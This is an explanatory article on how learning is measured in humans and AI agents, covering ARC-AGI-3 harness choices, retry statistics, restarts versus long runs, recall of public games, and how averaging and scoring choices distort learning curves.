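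François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He still saw "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes results from both harnesses and treats them as answers to separate questions.

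The Decoder also describes an unresolved question about whether ARC Prize connected to OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If so, the common harness had treated the models differently from the start.

The line between general settings and game-specific help is not always clear. Zeng and colleagues tested four set-ups, using three models, on the public games. The set-ups scored between 1.2% and 20.2% in the official harness. In the developers' own coding tools, which let a model keep files and run programs, they scored between 45.4% and 62.3%. In Schema, the researchers' own harness, they scored between 86.1% and 99.2%.

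Schema has the model write its understanding of the game as a program that predicts the result of each move. The harness checks the program against every move so far and interrupts a plan as soon as a prediction fails. On the ten hardest games, replacing the program with written notes lowered Opus 4.8's score from 72.9% to 58.8%. Schema contains no information about any particular game, and it also helped on DiG-bench, a different set of games with hidden rules. But its designers decided that the model should build and test theories in this way, which is one of the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 was meant to measure.

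Retained reasoning is the better setting for comparing models with people, since no human tester lost their plan after every move. The Standard harness is better for testing which models can cope with very little support. Astra's notes show that this is a real skill, but human scores are a poor baseline for it because people didn't have to play with so little support.

### What stayed unequal

People and agents received the same instructions and list of available actions, but people also learned from earlier games. Someone who played nine games in a session had played an average of four others before each one. From those games, they knew that the first level is a gentle introduction, that restarting is harmless, and that new objects usually matter. An agent began its ninth game without any experience from the first eight.

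The foundation tried to make the games different from one another. It considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. This limits how much people can reuse particular rules, but they can still become more familiar with the format. Comparing people's first games with their later ones would help show how much they benefited from earlier play, although tiredness could hide part of the effect.

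The agents also had advantages. They had an exact record of recent moves and could keep written notes, while people had no scratch pad and could not run code. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a more elaborate harness where it could write programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra built separate tools for finding routes, planning fights and predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

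People and agents also had different limits. People had at most 30 minutes per game. Agents had no comparable limit on thinking time, but the technical report describes stopping them after five times the human number of actions on a level. An agent that finished just inside that limit would score only 4% for the level, so stopping agents there lowers their scores very little.

### How people and models learned the games

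Action counts can't show what a player was thinking. Pushing the same object five times could be an experiment, a plan or a mistake. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played the public games. The researchers recruited people online, gave them a practice game, and told them that detailed commentary mattered more than speed. If a player fell silent for about ten seconds, a reminder appeared.

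The dataset, released in October 2026, contains 144 completed games by 64 people and 250 published games by AI agents. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling, and the researchers checked samples by hand. In the largest check, they agreed with 97 of 100 labels.

People and models had much in common. People compared the game with a familiar one in 26% of their games, and agents with specialised harnesses did so in 22% of their successful games. One person thought an object was a teleporting pipe from *Super Mario*, tried it and dropped the idea. People and models both corrected about three quarters of the wrong rules they had accepted.

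In half of their games, people gave rough descriptions of what they learned, while agents did so in 14% of theirs. For example, one person said that an enemy followed the player's path and planned to lead it on a detour, but didn't work out how far behind it would be. An agent playing the same game listed the exact rows an enemy visited and counted the moves in its route.

People were also more likely to explore an unfamiliar situation without a particular theory in mind. This made up 41% of the actions they took to gather information, compared with 11% for the agents. Both groups spent about half of their information-gathering actions testing a specific idea.

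People took longer than agents with harnesses to show that they had recognised a rule, averaging 91 actions after first encountering it, compared with 24 for the agents. Part of this difference may arise because agents write down explicit rules, whereas people may understand a rule long before they mention it.

The dataset includes only successful human games, and talking aloud may change how people play. The agents also used different models, budgets and harnesses. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the differences without claiming to show what caused them.

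The dataset includes runs of Astra at maximum effort with two different memory setups. It completed 12 of the 25 public games with the Standard harness and all 25 with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, it later lost or distorted its understanding of 55 of the 221 rules it had recognised. The researchers recorded this for only 4 of 132 rules with the Provider Adapter. They may have missed some cases because more of Astra's reasoning was hidden in the Provider Adapter runs, but the difference is what one would expect if the Standard harness made the model forget rules it had already worked out.

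## Telling learning apart from repeated tries

An agent that keeps its memory can improve with practice, but its score may also rise without any learning. Many benchmarks for long tasks report the best score so far, which can never fall and has another chance to rise with every extra try. For example, one roll of a die averages 3.5, the best of three rolls averages about 5.0, and the best of ten averages about 5.8, even though later rolls are no better on average than earlier ones.

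### The chance of succeeding at least once

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p and no try affects another. One try fails with probability 1 − p, two tries both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. In every other case at least one try succeeds, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 0.2 and k is 10, the chance that every try fails is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one success is about 89%.

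| Number of tries | Chance of success on the latest try | Chance of at least one success so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% |
| 3 | 20% | 49% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% |
| 10 | 20% | 89% |
| 20 | 20% | 99% |

On a graph, the right-hand column would look like a typical learning curve, steep at first and then flat, but the middle column shows that nothing was learned. The same formula applies to the lock-picker without memory, with p = 0.1.

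The formula needs the value of p for each task, not the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving each task in half of a benchmark and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate on a single try is 20%. Using that average in the formula predicts that the agent will have solved 89% of the tasks after ten tries, but it will have solved only about 50%.

Many long tasks give a score that could always be higher, with no pass mark. For these tasks, *Humans Still Beat Agents in the Long Horizon* (Mang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a related rule. If one agent makes 20 independent tries and an identical agent makes 10, each of the 30 tries is equally likely to give the best result, so the first agent wins with probability 20/30, or two thirds.

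The same reasoning applies to *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models 12 or 24 hours on each of 25 tasks to make the software that trains and runs AI models more efficient. In 135 of the 150 runs, the best score improved during the second half of the time. If the tries were independent and spread evenly over the run, the best result would fall in the second half about half the time, or in 75 runs. To reach 135 by luck, the agents would have needed about nine times as many tries in the second half as in the first. They were probably building on their earlier efforts, though the count doesn't show how.

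### One long run against several fresh starts

A more direct test gives an agent the same total time in two ways. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, using tasks from a benchmark built at the technology company ByteDance. The benchmark's 134 tasks include rewriting large programs, writing proofs that a computer can check, and playing complex games. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on each. Agents work for at least 12 hours and can submit their work to hidden tests and use the feedback to improve it.

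For this test, the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 for 12 hours on each of 17 tasks under two conditions. In one, it worked continuously and kept its files and feedback history. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts. The harness deleted everything between attempts, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points out of 100, compared with 36.1 for the restarts.

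The continuous result is an average of three runs per task. To estimate the restart curve, the researchers took every possible group of one or more of the six attempts, found the best score in each group, and averaged those scores for each group size. Suppose the six attempts at a task scored 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. The average score for a single attempt is 35, which is the estimate for two hours. Across the 15 possible pairs, the better score averages 46.7, which is the estimate for four hours. This way, the curve doesn't depend on which attempt came first.

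The full 12 hours allow only one selection, all six attempts, so the estimate is their highest score. The figure of 36.1 therefore rests on one set of attempts per task and is less certain than the earlier points on the curve. It also applies only to two-hour attempts, and three four-hour attempts might have done better or worse.

The 6.9-point gap is evidence that repeated tries alone don't explain the continuous agent's progress. It doesn't show how much the agent learned, because a continuous run keeps unfinished work as well as knowledge, and that work would help even an agent that remembered nothing. Each restarted agent had to rebuild its program or proof from scratch, and some tasks may take longer than two hours.

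One run described by Zhu and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate learning from repeated tries. GPT-5.5 spent 12 hours reconstructing a published analysis of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points, but that score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. Feedback identified the main obstacle as the motion of the two objects that produced the waves. This part also counted for more of the score than any other, so the agent concentrated on it. Once it worked, the agent left it alone and corrected other errors. The agent needed knowledge to choose the next problem, and it needed the saved program so that it didn't have to solve the previous one again.

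In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues started a new conversation at least every two hours but left the agent's files in place, including a progress log. On 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 points this way and 42.6 in ordinary continuous runs. GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 and 26.1. Restarting the conversation while keeping the files didn't lower the average scores, although scores on single tasks moved by as much as 20 points in either direction. But the files held both notes and unfinished work, so this experiment doesn't separate their effects either.

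To measure the value of knowledge alone, an evaluator has to keep an agent's notes but remove the work it has already done. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) comes close to this. It compares 13 agents that had spent 30 hours on a virtual island with 13 otherwise identical agents whose memory files were still blank templates. When asked to place objects on a spire, the experienced agents placed 10.3 on average and the new ones 3.5. The advantage therefore came from what the experienced agents had written down. *AhaBench* (2026) similarly keeps a later test the same while varying the experience that comes before it.

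Comparisons between long runs and restarts can also go wrong if agents stop early. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied recorded runs from AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks, and FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks. On AutoLab, the agent chose to stop in 66% of runs, and GPT-5.5 typically used only 21% of its allotted time.

Zheng and colleagues used the recordings to calculate how scores would have changed under other rules. Using the leftover time for a fresh run whenever an agent quit would have raised the average score by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. Interrupting agents that were still working a tenth of the way through, and giving their remaining time to a fresh run, would have lowered the average by 5.8 and 5.1 points respectively. Restarts can therefore beat a single long run just because the long run ended early. EdgeBench reduces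 this problem by prompting agents to continue when they try to stop. Hu and colleagues also compared long and short runs for two models, and Zheng and colleagues report that the better choice depended on the model.

### Why people have no matching control

Nobody can delete a person's memory between tries, so the no-memory control exists only on the agent's side.

First attempts by different people are a poor guide to how often one person would succeed through repeated tries alone, because a 20% success rate among newcomers doesn't show whether they all have the same chance. If they do, a person who plays ten times and learns nothing has an 89% chance of winning at least once. If instead one person in five always wins and the others never do, a randomly chosen person's chance of winning at least once in ten tries is still 20%.

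The order of a person's scores is more useful. If a player isn't changing, every order of the same scores is equally likely, and late scores should be no higher than early ones on average. This check works for both people and agents, but it detects any kind of improvement, whether the player understands the game better or is only more familiar with the controls.

Mang and colleagues instead compared people's progress with what independent tries would produce. They used a two-week programming contest from 2022, before capable coding agents were widely available. Contestants wrote programs that drew rectangles on a grid to earn points, and the leaderboard kept each person's best score. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Under their rule for independent tries, each doubling of the number of tries adds the same amount to the rating.

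Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 improved quickly at first, but by the end of 24 hours they were gaining less than they would have from independent tries. The leading contestants started slowly, then gained more than they would have from independent tries and eventually passed both agents.

The researchers chose the contestants from the top 10 and top 50 of the final standings, which favours people who kept improving. The result is therefore good evidence that some people do much more than retry, but weak evidence about a typical person. It also covers only one contest, with five runs per agent. The agents' slowdown need not contradict the EdgeBench result, which came from a newer Claude model and 17 other tasks. An agent may learn a lot and still get stuck on one approach when a fresh start might have found a better one.

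### Learning or remembering

An agent can also improve by making better use of something it learned in training. This could happen in the text adventures that He and colleagues used to test EvoTest. Their benchmark, Jericho Test-Time Learning, uses six published games from the Jericho collection: *Detective*, *Library*, *Zork1*, *Zork3*, *Balances* and *Temple*. The game returns to the same starting state after each episode of up to 110 steps, so the researchers conclude that any improvement is "solely attributable to the agent's internal learning process."

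Every attempt started identically, so the game did not become easier. The scores of the agent without memory stayed flat, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the other agents' gains. Neither check rules out recall, because the games and their solutions are public. A model may not use what it knows on the first attempt, but feedback could help it recognise the game or get past an obstacle that had stopped it from following a remembered route. In EvoTest, the model that rewrites the instructions after each episode could also add a solution it remembers. An agent without memory gets none of this help, so its scores would stay flat whether the others were learning or remembering.

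Newer models remember some of these games. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 54 Jericho games and later added results for GPT-6 Astra. On the first step of *Zork1*, the summary of Astra's reasoning included "I know the classic walkthrough." Earlier models would start a remembered sequence and then get stuck after a death or a surprise, whereas Astra recovered. Its average score rose from 24.9% of the available points after 100 steps to 66.9% after 500. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that part of such a score comes from carrying out a remembered plan, and recommend writing new games and keeping them unpublished.

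This doesn't prove that recall produced the gains He and colleagues found with older models. EvoTest raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 0.21 to 0.94 on *Detective*, but only from 0.03 to 0.14 on *Zork1*, one of the most famous text adventures. The smaller gain on *Zork1* is weak evidence against recall as the main cause. Recall might be expected to help most on a famous game, but *Zork1* is also much too long to finish in 110 steps. Researchers still use Jericho to measure learning. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, reports results over 50 episodes.

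Some evaluators question the model to find out what it already knows. *FlashAdventure* (2025) asked two models about specific situations in adventure games. GPT-4o showed signs of prior knowledge or false memories in three of ten answers, and in one case it knew what to do but failed to do it when playing. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) tests whether models can reproduce fans' transcripts of the courtroom game *Ace Attorney*. These checks can expose recall but can't rule it out, since a model might fail a question and still recognise the situation during play.

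Zhu and colleagues try to reduce the effect of prior knowledge by choosing 18 tasks on which different models score similarly on their first attempt. They then measure how much each model gains in two hours. By this measure, learning speed increased about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Similar first scores make it less likely that one model had a head start, but a model may have relevant knowledge that it didn't use on its first attempt.

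Inventing new rules is a stronger safeguard. In one *Learn2Play Bench* game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard does not. A model that relies on its general knowledge will work hard and not get promoted, so it has to learn the real rule from the game's feedback. It can still use general skills, such as changing one thing at a time, but so can a person. The safeguard weakens once the games are public, because later models may train on them.

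### Three controls together

In the earlier example, a king refuses red food and the player has to work this out. An evaluator could test an agent in three conditions and record the score of every episode:

- In a no-memory control, the harness deletes the agent's memory after each episode.
- In a same-task control, the agent keeps its memory and gets the same menu every time.
- In a new-instance test, the agent keeps its memory and gets a new menu every time, but the king still refuses red food.

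| Explanation | No memory | Same menu, with memory | New menus, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is only getting lucky | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| It memorises the safe dishes | Flat | Rises | Flat |
| It learns to avoid red food | Flat | Rises | Rises |
| It knew the rule and used it immediately | High from the start | High from the start | High from the start |
| It knew the rule but needed a reminder | Flat | Rises | Rises |

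The three controls can't distinguish an agent that learns the rule from one that already knew it and only needed a reminder, because both produce the same pattern. The rule therefore has to be new to the agent. *Learn2Play Bench* combines invented rules with all three controls.

Real results are rarely this clear, because an agent may learn part of the rule and memorise the rest, and new menus may be harder than the original. Giving the same new menu to an agent with no experience helps, because any difference between the two agents' results then reflects the first agent's experience.

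### Checking a published curve

*Meta-TTL* (2026) reports that an agent scored 10, 15, 15, 15, 20 and 25 over six episodes of *Balances*, one of the Jericho games. A reader can check a curve like this in five steps.

1. Find out whether it shows each episode or the best so far. This one shows each episode. A best-so-far curve needs a comparison with independent tries over the same total time.
2. Ask whether luck could explain it. A no-memory curve is the best check. Without one, look at the order. These six scores have 120 possible orders and only one of them never falls, so an agent that wasn't changing would have a 1 in 120 chance of producing it. The evidence is weaker if somebody picked the example because it looked good.
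3. Find out what carried over. The game restarted each time, so the agent kept no unfinished work. It did receive a numbered list of commands to type from the beginning, which another model revised between episodes.
4. Look for a test with new details. This example has none, and a fixed list of commands would probably fail if the layout changed. The curve is therefore evidence of a memorised route more than of a general rule.
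5. Ask whether the model could have known the answer already. The researchers left *Balances* out of their own training, but the game is public and the underlying model may have read about it earlier. The agent did try a wrong solution to a puzzle about a pair of scales in episode 3 and find the right one later, so at least part of the improvement probably came from trial and error.

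## How learning curves are measured and what distorts them

A learning curve plots performance against experience. To draw one, a researcher must decide what counts as experience, how to score performance and how to combine the results of several learners. Each choice can change which of two learners seems to learn faster, even with the same recordings of their play.

### What counts as experience

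Suppose a person and an agent both practise a game until they win 80% of the time. The table shows invented figures for how much practice each needed.

| Unit of experience | Person | Agent | Who needed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 10 | 25 | Person |
| Actions | 2,000 | 1,500 | Agent |
| Hours | 5 | 1 | Agent |
| Money | $100 | $150 | Person |
| Tokens | None | 30 million | No comparison possible |

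The agent needs more episodes than the person but fewer actions, because it loses quickly. Its episodes average 60 actions, and the person's average 200. The person costs $20 an hour and the agent costs $5 per million tokens, so a price cut could change which one costs less even if both learn exactly as before.

Counting episodes gives an attempt that ends after ten moves the same weight as one that lasts an hour. In games where better players survive longer, later episodes also contain more practice than earlier ones. Counting actions, as ARC-AGI-3 does, avoids this problem but ignores thinking. A person can stare at the board for ten minutes before a move, and a model can write thousands of words of reasoning. Counting hours includes the thinking, but the total also depends on how fast a person types and how fast the provider's computers run.

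Tokens and money are most useful as measures for comparing agents with each other. For example, the costly transcripts in the tests by Zhao and colleagues look much better on a graph of success per attempt than on a graph of success per dollar.

The best unit depends on what is scarce. Actions matter most if each wrong move could damage equipment, but an employer may care more about hours or money.

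### The Atari comparisons

The best-known dispute about human and machine learning speed concerned Atari video games. In 2015, DeepMind published the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned 49 of these games by reinforcement learning. Unlike the language-model agents in most recent tests, it learned by changing its weights. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula that DeepMind used to compare it with a professional games tester:

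human-normalised score = 100 × (agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score).

Random play scores 0% and the tester scores 100%. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, while networks of this kind needed hundreds of hours. The formula includes only the scores, so the percentages don't reflect this difference in practice time.

In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) measured how quickly people learn Atari games. They recruited people online who had never played their assigned game, told them only which keys they could use, and asked them to play for at least 15 minutes. They compared the results with published results from an improved version of DQN. They deliberately chose two games in which people did better than the fully trained network, *Frostbite* and *Venture*, and two in which the network did better, *Amidar* and *Stargunner*.

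People beat random play within a minute. In all four games, they needed only a few minutes to pass the score that the network reached after 115 hours, and in three they reached the tester's level within the 15 minutes. People therefore learned all four games faster, measured in hours of play, but the network scored higher than they did on *Amidar* and *Stargunner* after its full 920 hours.

The human curves show each person's best score so far, which can rise through repeated tries alone. People also started with a working visual system, while the network had to learn to interpret images from scratch. Tsividis and colleagues call the comparison by hours unfair for this reason, so they also compared how fast each was improving when their scores were equal. This removes the effect of the network's slow start, but a person and a network with the same score may still know very different things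 about the game.

Hours of play also leave out any learning that happens between moves. DQN stored its past experience and trained on it repeatedly, a technique called experience replay. Google Research reports that performance fell severely without it. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) plots the progress of people and networks on *Frostbite* in hours of game experience, and notes that these hours exclude replay. They also exclude any time people may spend going over a game in their heads between attempts.

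Researchers have since greatly reduced how much play agents need. The Atari 100K benchmark allows an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, which is just under two hours of play per game, about as much practice as the tester had. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) describes the first agent to beat the human score within this limit on both the mean and the median across games.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler type of agent that reached human level in about six hours on one graphics processor, as measured by the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. The agent makes eight learning updates per action, 32 times as many as DQN, which made one every four actions.

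Agents that need equal amounts of play can differ greatly in how much computing they need. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) compares three agents with similar overall scores. Learning from two hours of *Breakout* took them 17, 27 and 75 hours on the same type of processor.

An agent can average above human level without matching people on every game. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), the best agent scored about 1,205 on *Alien* after 100,000 actions, compared with 7,128 for the human, which is 15% on the normalised scale. Agents that beat the human benchmark on every game have needed far more play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports success on all 57 games in a larger set after 390 million frames per game, or about 75 days of continuous play. An earlier agent, Agent57, needed 78 billion frames,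 or about 41 years.

Matching the tester after two hours also doesn't show that an agent learns as fast as people can, because the benchmark includes only the tester's score after practice and not how long the tester took to reach it. In a study by Tsividis and colleagues, newcomers reached the tester's score within 15 minutes on three of four games, at least by their best scores.

### Turning a curve into a number

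Researchers often summarise a learning curve with one of four measures:

- The best score is the highest score in any episode.
- The mean score is the average over all episodes.
- The learning gain is the average of the late episodes minus the average of the early ones.
- The learning slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores, in points per episode.

If x is the episode number, y is the score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, then

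slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ Σ(x − x̄)²,

where Σ means adding up over all the episodes. The table applies these measures to two invented learners.

| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 70, 72, 74, 75, 75 | 20, 35, 50, 60, 65 |
| Best score | 75 | 65 |
| Mean score | 73.2 | 46 |
| Gain (last two minus first two) | 4 | 35 |
| Slope | 1.3 | 11.5 |

For learner A, the first two scores average 71 and the last two average 75, so the gain is 4. For the slope, the five episodes are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 steps from the middle one. Multiplying each step by its score and adding the products gives −140 − 72 + 0 + 75 + 150 = 13. The squares of the steps add up to 10, so the slope is 13 ÷ 10 = 1.3.

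Learner B improves almost nine times as much as learner A by either measure, yet does worse in every episode. Someone who needs the task done well should choose A. The result is weaker evidence of which one learns better, because A may have known most of the game before starting. A benchmark that ranks agents only by gain or slope would favor agents that start poorly.

Asawa and colleagues measure gain differently, by comparing scores on the same problem with and without experience. A difference between early and late episodes may also reflect easier tasks later on or, for people, greater familiarity with the controls.

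Both measures also depend on which episodes the researcher includes. Subtracting the first score from the last gives gains of 5 and 45, but each gain rests on only two scores, either of which could be due to luck. The slope depends on how long the test runs. If learner B played five more episodes and scored 65 in all of them, its slope would fall from 11.5 to 4.3, even though it had forgotten nothing.

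The best score doesn't show when the improvement happened or whether it lasted, but Atari researchers have often reported it anyway. For example, *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) lists the best result from all evaluation periods during training. Reporting the best score favours an agent with erratic performance over a steady one with the same average.

### Ceilings, starting points and scales

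A learner near the maximum score has little room to improve. One way to allow for this is to divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (late average − early average) ÷ (maximum score − early average).

If the maximum is 100, learner A achieved 4 ÷ 29, or 14%, of its possible gain and learner B achieved 35 ÷ 72.5, or 48%. If the maximum is 75, A achieved all of its possible gain and B only 74%. The ranking therefore depends on the maximum, which is unknown for many long tasks. The measure is also unreliable for learners who start close to the maximum, because a single point can take someone who starts at 74 out of 75 from 0% to 100% of their possible gain.

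Selecting learners because their first scores were low can also exaggerate learning. Some of them will have been unlucky, and their next scores will probably be higher even if they learn nothing.

The scoring rule can also make some improvements look larger on the curve than others, as the squaring in ARC-AGI-3 does. An agent that cuts its actions on a level from four times the human baseline to twice the baseline gains about 19 points. Cutting them from twice the baseline to the baseline gains 75. Both changes halve the number of actions, but the second looks four times as large on the graph.

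Tsividis and colleagues measured improvement on a logarithmic scale, where going from 100 points to 200 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. On a raw point scale, the second improvement would count ten times as much as the first. Neither scale is correct for every game, because equal gains in points rarely reflect equal gains in skill.

The method of averaging scores across games also affects the result. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) reports that the agent IRIS achieved a "superhuman" mean of 105% of the human score on Atari 100K. Its interquartile mean was only 50%, and it beat people on 10 of the 26 games. Normalised scores have no upper limit, so a few very high ones can lift the mean far above a typical result.

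### How averages change the shape of a curve

Suppose ten learners play a game for ten episodes, and each scores 0 until they discover the rule and 100 from then on. The first discovers it in episode 1, the second in episode 2, and so on. Their average score rises in a straight line from 10 in the first episode to 100 in the tenth. This suggests steady progress of 10 points per episode, although no learner ever improved by 10 points.

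Psychologists have long known that an average learning curve can misrepresent the individuals behind it. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning in animals, quotes the psychologist Krechevsky arguing in the 1930s that researchers have to study "the actual individual as an individual." *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* summarises William Estes's more general argument from 1956 that the same average curve can come from an infinite variety of individual curves, so its shape generally can't show what the individual curves look like. The paper applies this to people who learn to sort objects by discovering a rule. The average on any block of trials probably mixes people who have found the rule with people who have not.

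In *The learning curve*, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) examined individual animals in several standard experiments, including pigeons learning to peck a lit key and mice learning to find their way in a water maze. The group averages rose gradually, but individual animals typically changed abruptly from untrained to trained behaviour. The researchers concluded that a group curve can't show how fast individual animals learn, and recommended recording when the new behaviour first appears in each one.

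Averaging also distorts curves when everyone learns gradually. For decades, psychologists believed that practice speeds people up according to a power law:

time = α + βN⁻ʳ,

where N is the number of repetitions, α is the time that remains after unlimited practice, β is the amount of time that practice can save, and r is the learning rate. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, describe how this belief arose and why it was probably wrong. In 1981, Newell and Rosenbloom found that the power law fitted averaged data better than an exponential curve, α + βe⁻ʳᴺ, in all 15 experiments they examined.

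On an exponential curve, each repetition removes the same proportion of the remaining delay, while on a power curve that proportion shrinks with practice, as if the ability to learn were running out.

Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) fitted power and exponential curves separately to each person and condition in 17 data sets, on tasks such as mental arithmetic and visual search. The exponential curve fitted better in most cases. Earlier researchers had averaged data from people who learned at different rates, and the average of several exponential curves can look like a power curve.

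For example, suppose two people each start 100 seconds slower than their eventual best time. With each repetition, one removes half of the remaining delay and the other removes a tenth.

| Repetitions | Fast learner's delay (seconds) | Slow learner's delay (seconds) | Average delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| 2 | 25 | 81 | 53 |
| 5 | 3 | 59 | 31 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 35 | 17 |

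The first repetition cuts the two people's average delay by 30%, but the eleventh cuts it by only about 10%. Learning seems to slow down, although each person learns at a constant rate, because the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain and nearly all the later improvement comes from the slow one. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) analyses this effect mathematically for learning and forgetting.

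The same thing happens with practical skills. In *Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both*, trainees tied a surgical knot 69 times using keyhole instruments. Most individual curves fitted a single phase of improvement, but the group averages fitted two, one fast and one slow. A teacher who saw only the averages might look for a second phase that most trainees never went through.

The exponential curve didn't settle the matter. Evans and colleagues reanalysed the same 17 data sets, along with another that contained sudden improvements. They allowed for a slow start by adding a delay, τ:

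time = α + β(τ + 1) ÷ (τ + eʳᴺ).

If τ is zero, this is the ordinary exponential curve. If τ is large, people improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. This version did best for a clear majority of task types, even after the researchers allowed for its greater flexibility.

They used a hierarchical model, which estimates a separate curve for each person but uses data from the whole group to make each estimate more precise. This helps because individual data are noisy, so fitting each person separately also has risks. *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits* (Estes and Maddox, 2005) compares the risks of relying on individual data with those of relying on averages.

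A simpler remedy is to plot every learner's curve faintly behind the average. Researchers can also line up the curves at the episode where each learner's score jumped. This would reveal the sudden change in the invented group of ten, but the method can also create a false one. If every player has a constant 20% chance of winning and researchers line up the curves at each player's first win, every earlier episode is a loss by definition.

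These problems also affect agents. Runs of the same model can discover a rule at different times, so the average over runs may rise smoothly even though each run contains a single jump.

### Dropouts, small groups and repeated scores

Suppose five people always score 40 in a game and five always score 80. The average is 60. If three of the weaker players get bored and leave, the average rises to 69, and once all five have left, it reaches 80. The curve goes up although nobody has improved. If the best players leave because they have finished the game, the average falls.

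Agents also drop out when a run crashes, exceeds its budget or ends because the agent chooses to stop, as happened in most of the AutoLab runs that Zheng and colleagues studied. Redrawing the curve with only the learners who completed every episode removes the false rise caused by dropout, but the result may not apply to those who left. Filling in a missing learner's last score keeps everyone in the average, but it assumes that they would have stopped improving.

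With few learners, one unusual person can change the shape of the average. *Behavioral Repertoire Influences the Rate and Nature of Learning in Climbing* shows individual curves for eight people practising the same climb. Four improved gradually, two or three improved suddenly and one didn't improve. An average of the eight would describe few of them well. Averages can be very uncertain even in larger groups. In the study by Tsividis and colleagues, the 71 people who played *Frostbite* without help had an average first score of 356, with a 95% confidence interval from 167 to 545.

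Recording more episodes per person only partly compensates for having few people. If 20 people play ten episodes each, the researcher has 200 scores, but a good player's scores will mostly be high and a poor player's mostly low. When n people each provide m scores, and any two scores from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the scores contain about as much information about the average as

n × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

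independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 200 scores are worth about 36. Treating them as 200 separate pieces of evidence would make the margin of error less than half as wide as it should be.

The same applies to an agent's scores within one run, which is why Froger and colleagues based their margins of error on whole sequences of tasks. A straightforward approach for learning curves is to calculate one gain or slope per person or run and base the margin of error on how much those values differ.

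Smoothing can hide what happens between episodes. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* examined results from 20 subjects over several training sessions. A moving average taken across the breaks between sessions produced a smooth S-shaped curve that hid the effects of the breaks. Averaging each session separately avoids this.

### Similar curves from different processes

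A person and an agent may have similar learning curves without learning in the same way. In *Learning to Play Like Humans*, Zhang and Long (2025) argue that their agent learns much as people do, based on the shape of its learning curves. The agent plays text adventures using a language model and three kinds of memory: a map, a list of commands that have worked, and lessons it writes whenever the score changes. It played ten episodes of 250 steps in each of nine games.

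For *Zork1*, Zhang and Long plotted the agent's best score so far, the number of words it had learned to use in commands and the number of rooms it had visited. The score rose in steps, which they link to human insight. The word count grew quickly and then slowly, which they compare to language learning. The room count levelled off, which they interpret as a shift from exploring to using what the agent knew. They conclude that the agent has "learning dynamics that parallel human cognitive strategies."

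The study didn't measure any human learning curves. Its only human data for *Zork1* is a single best playthrough, which scored 350 points in 412 steps. This playthrough shows how well someone can play the game, but not how people learn it.

The shapes of the curves are also weak evidence, because simpler processes produce them too. A best-so-far score always moves in steps, since it stays flat until the player beats the record. *Zork1* also awards points several at a time, such as five for finding an egg. An agent that typed random commands would still produce steps, though probably fewer.

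The other two curves count different items from a limited supply, so they have to level off eventually. Suppose a player lands in one of 63 rooms at random on every step, with no memory and no strategy. The expected number of different rooms visited after n steps is

63 × (1 − (62/63)ⁿ),

which gives about 35 rooms after 50 steps, 50 after 100 and 60 after 200. This curve also rises steeply and then flattens, although the player has learned nothing. Zhang and Long also point to a positive association between the agent's knowledge and its success. But best scores and running totals can only rise, so they tend to rise together even if neither affects the other.

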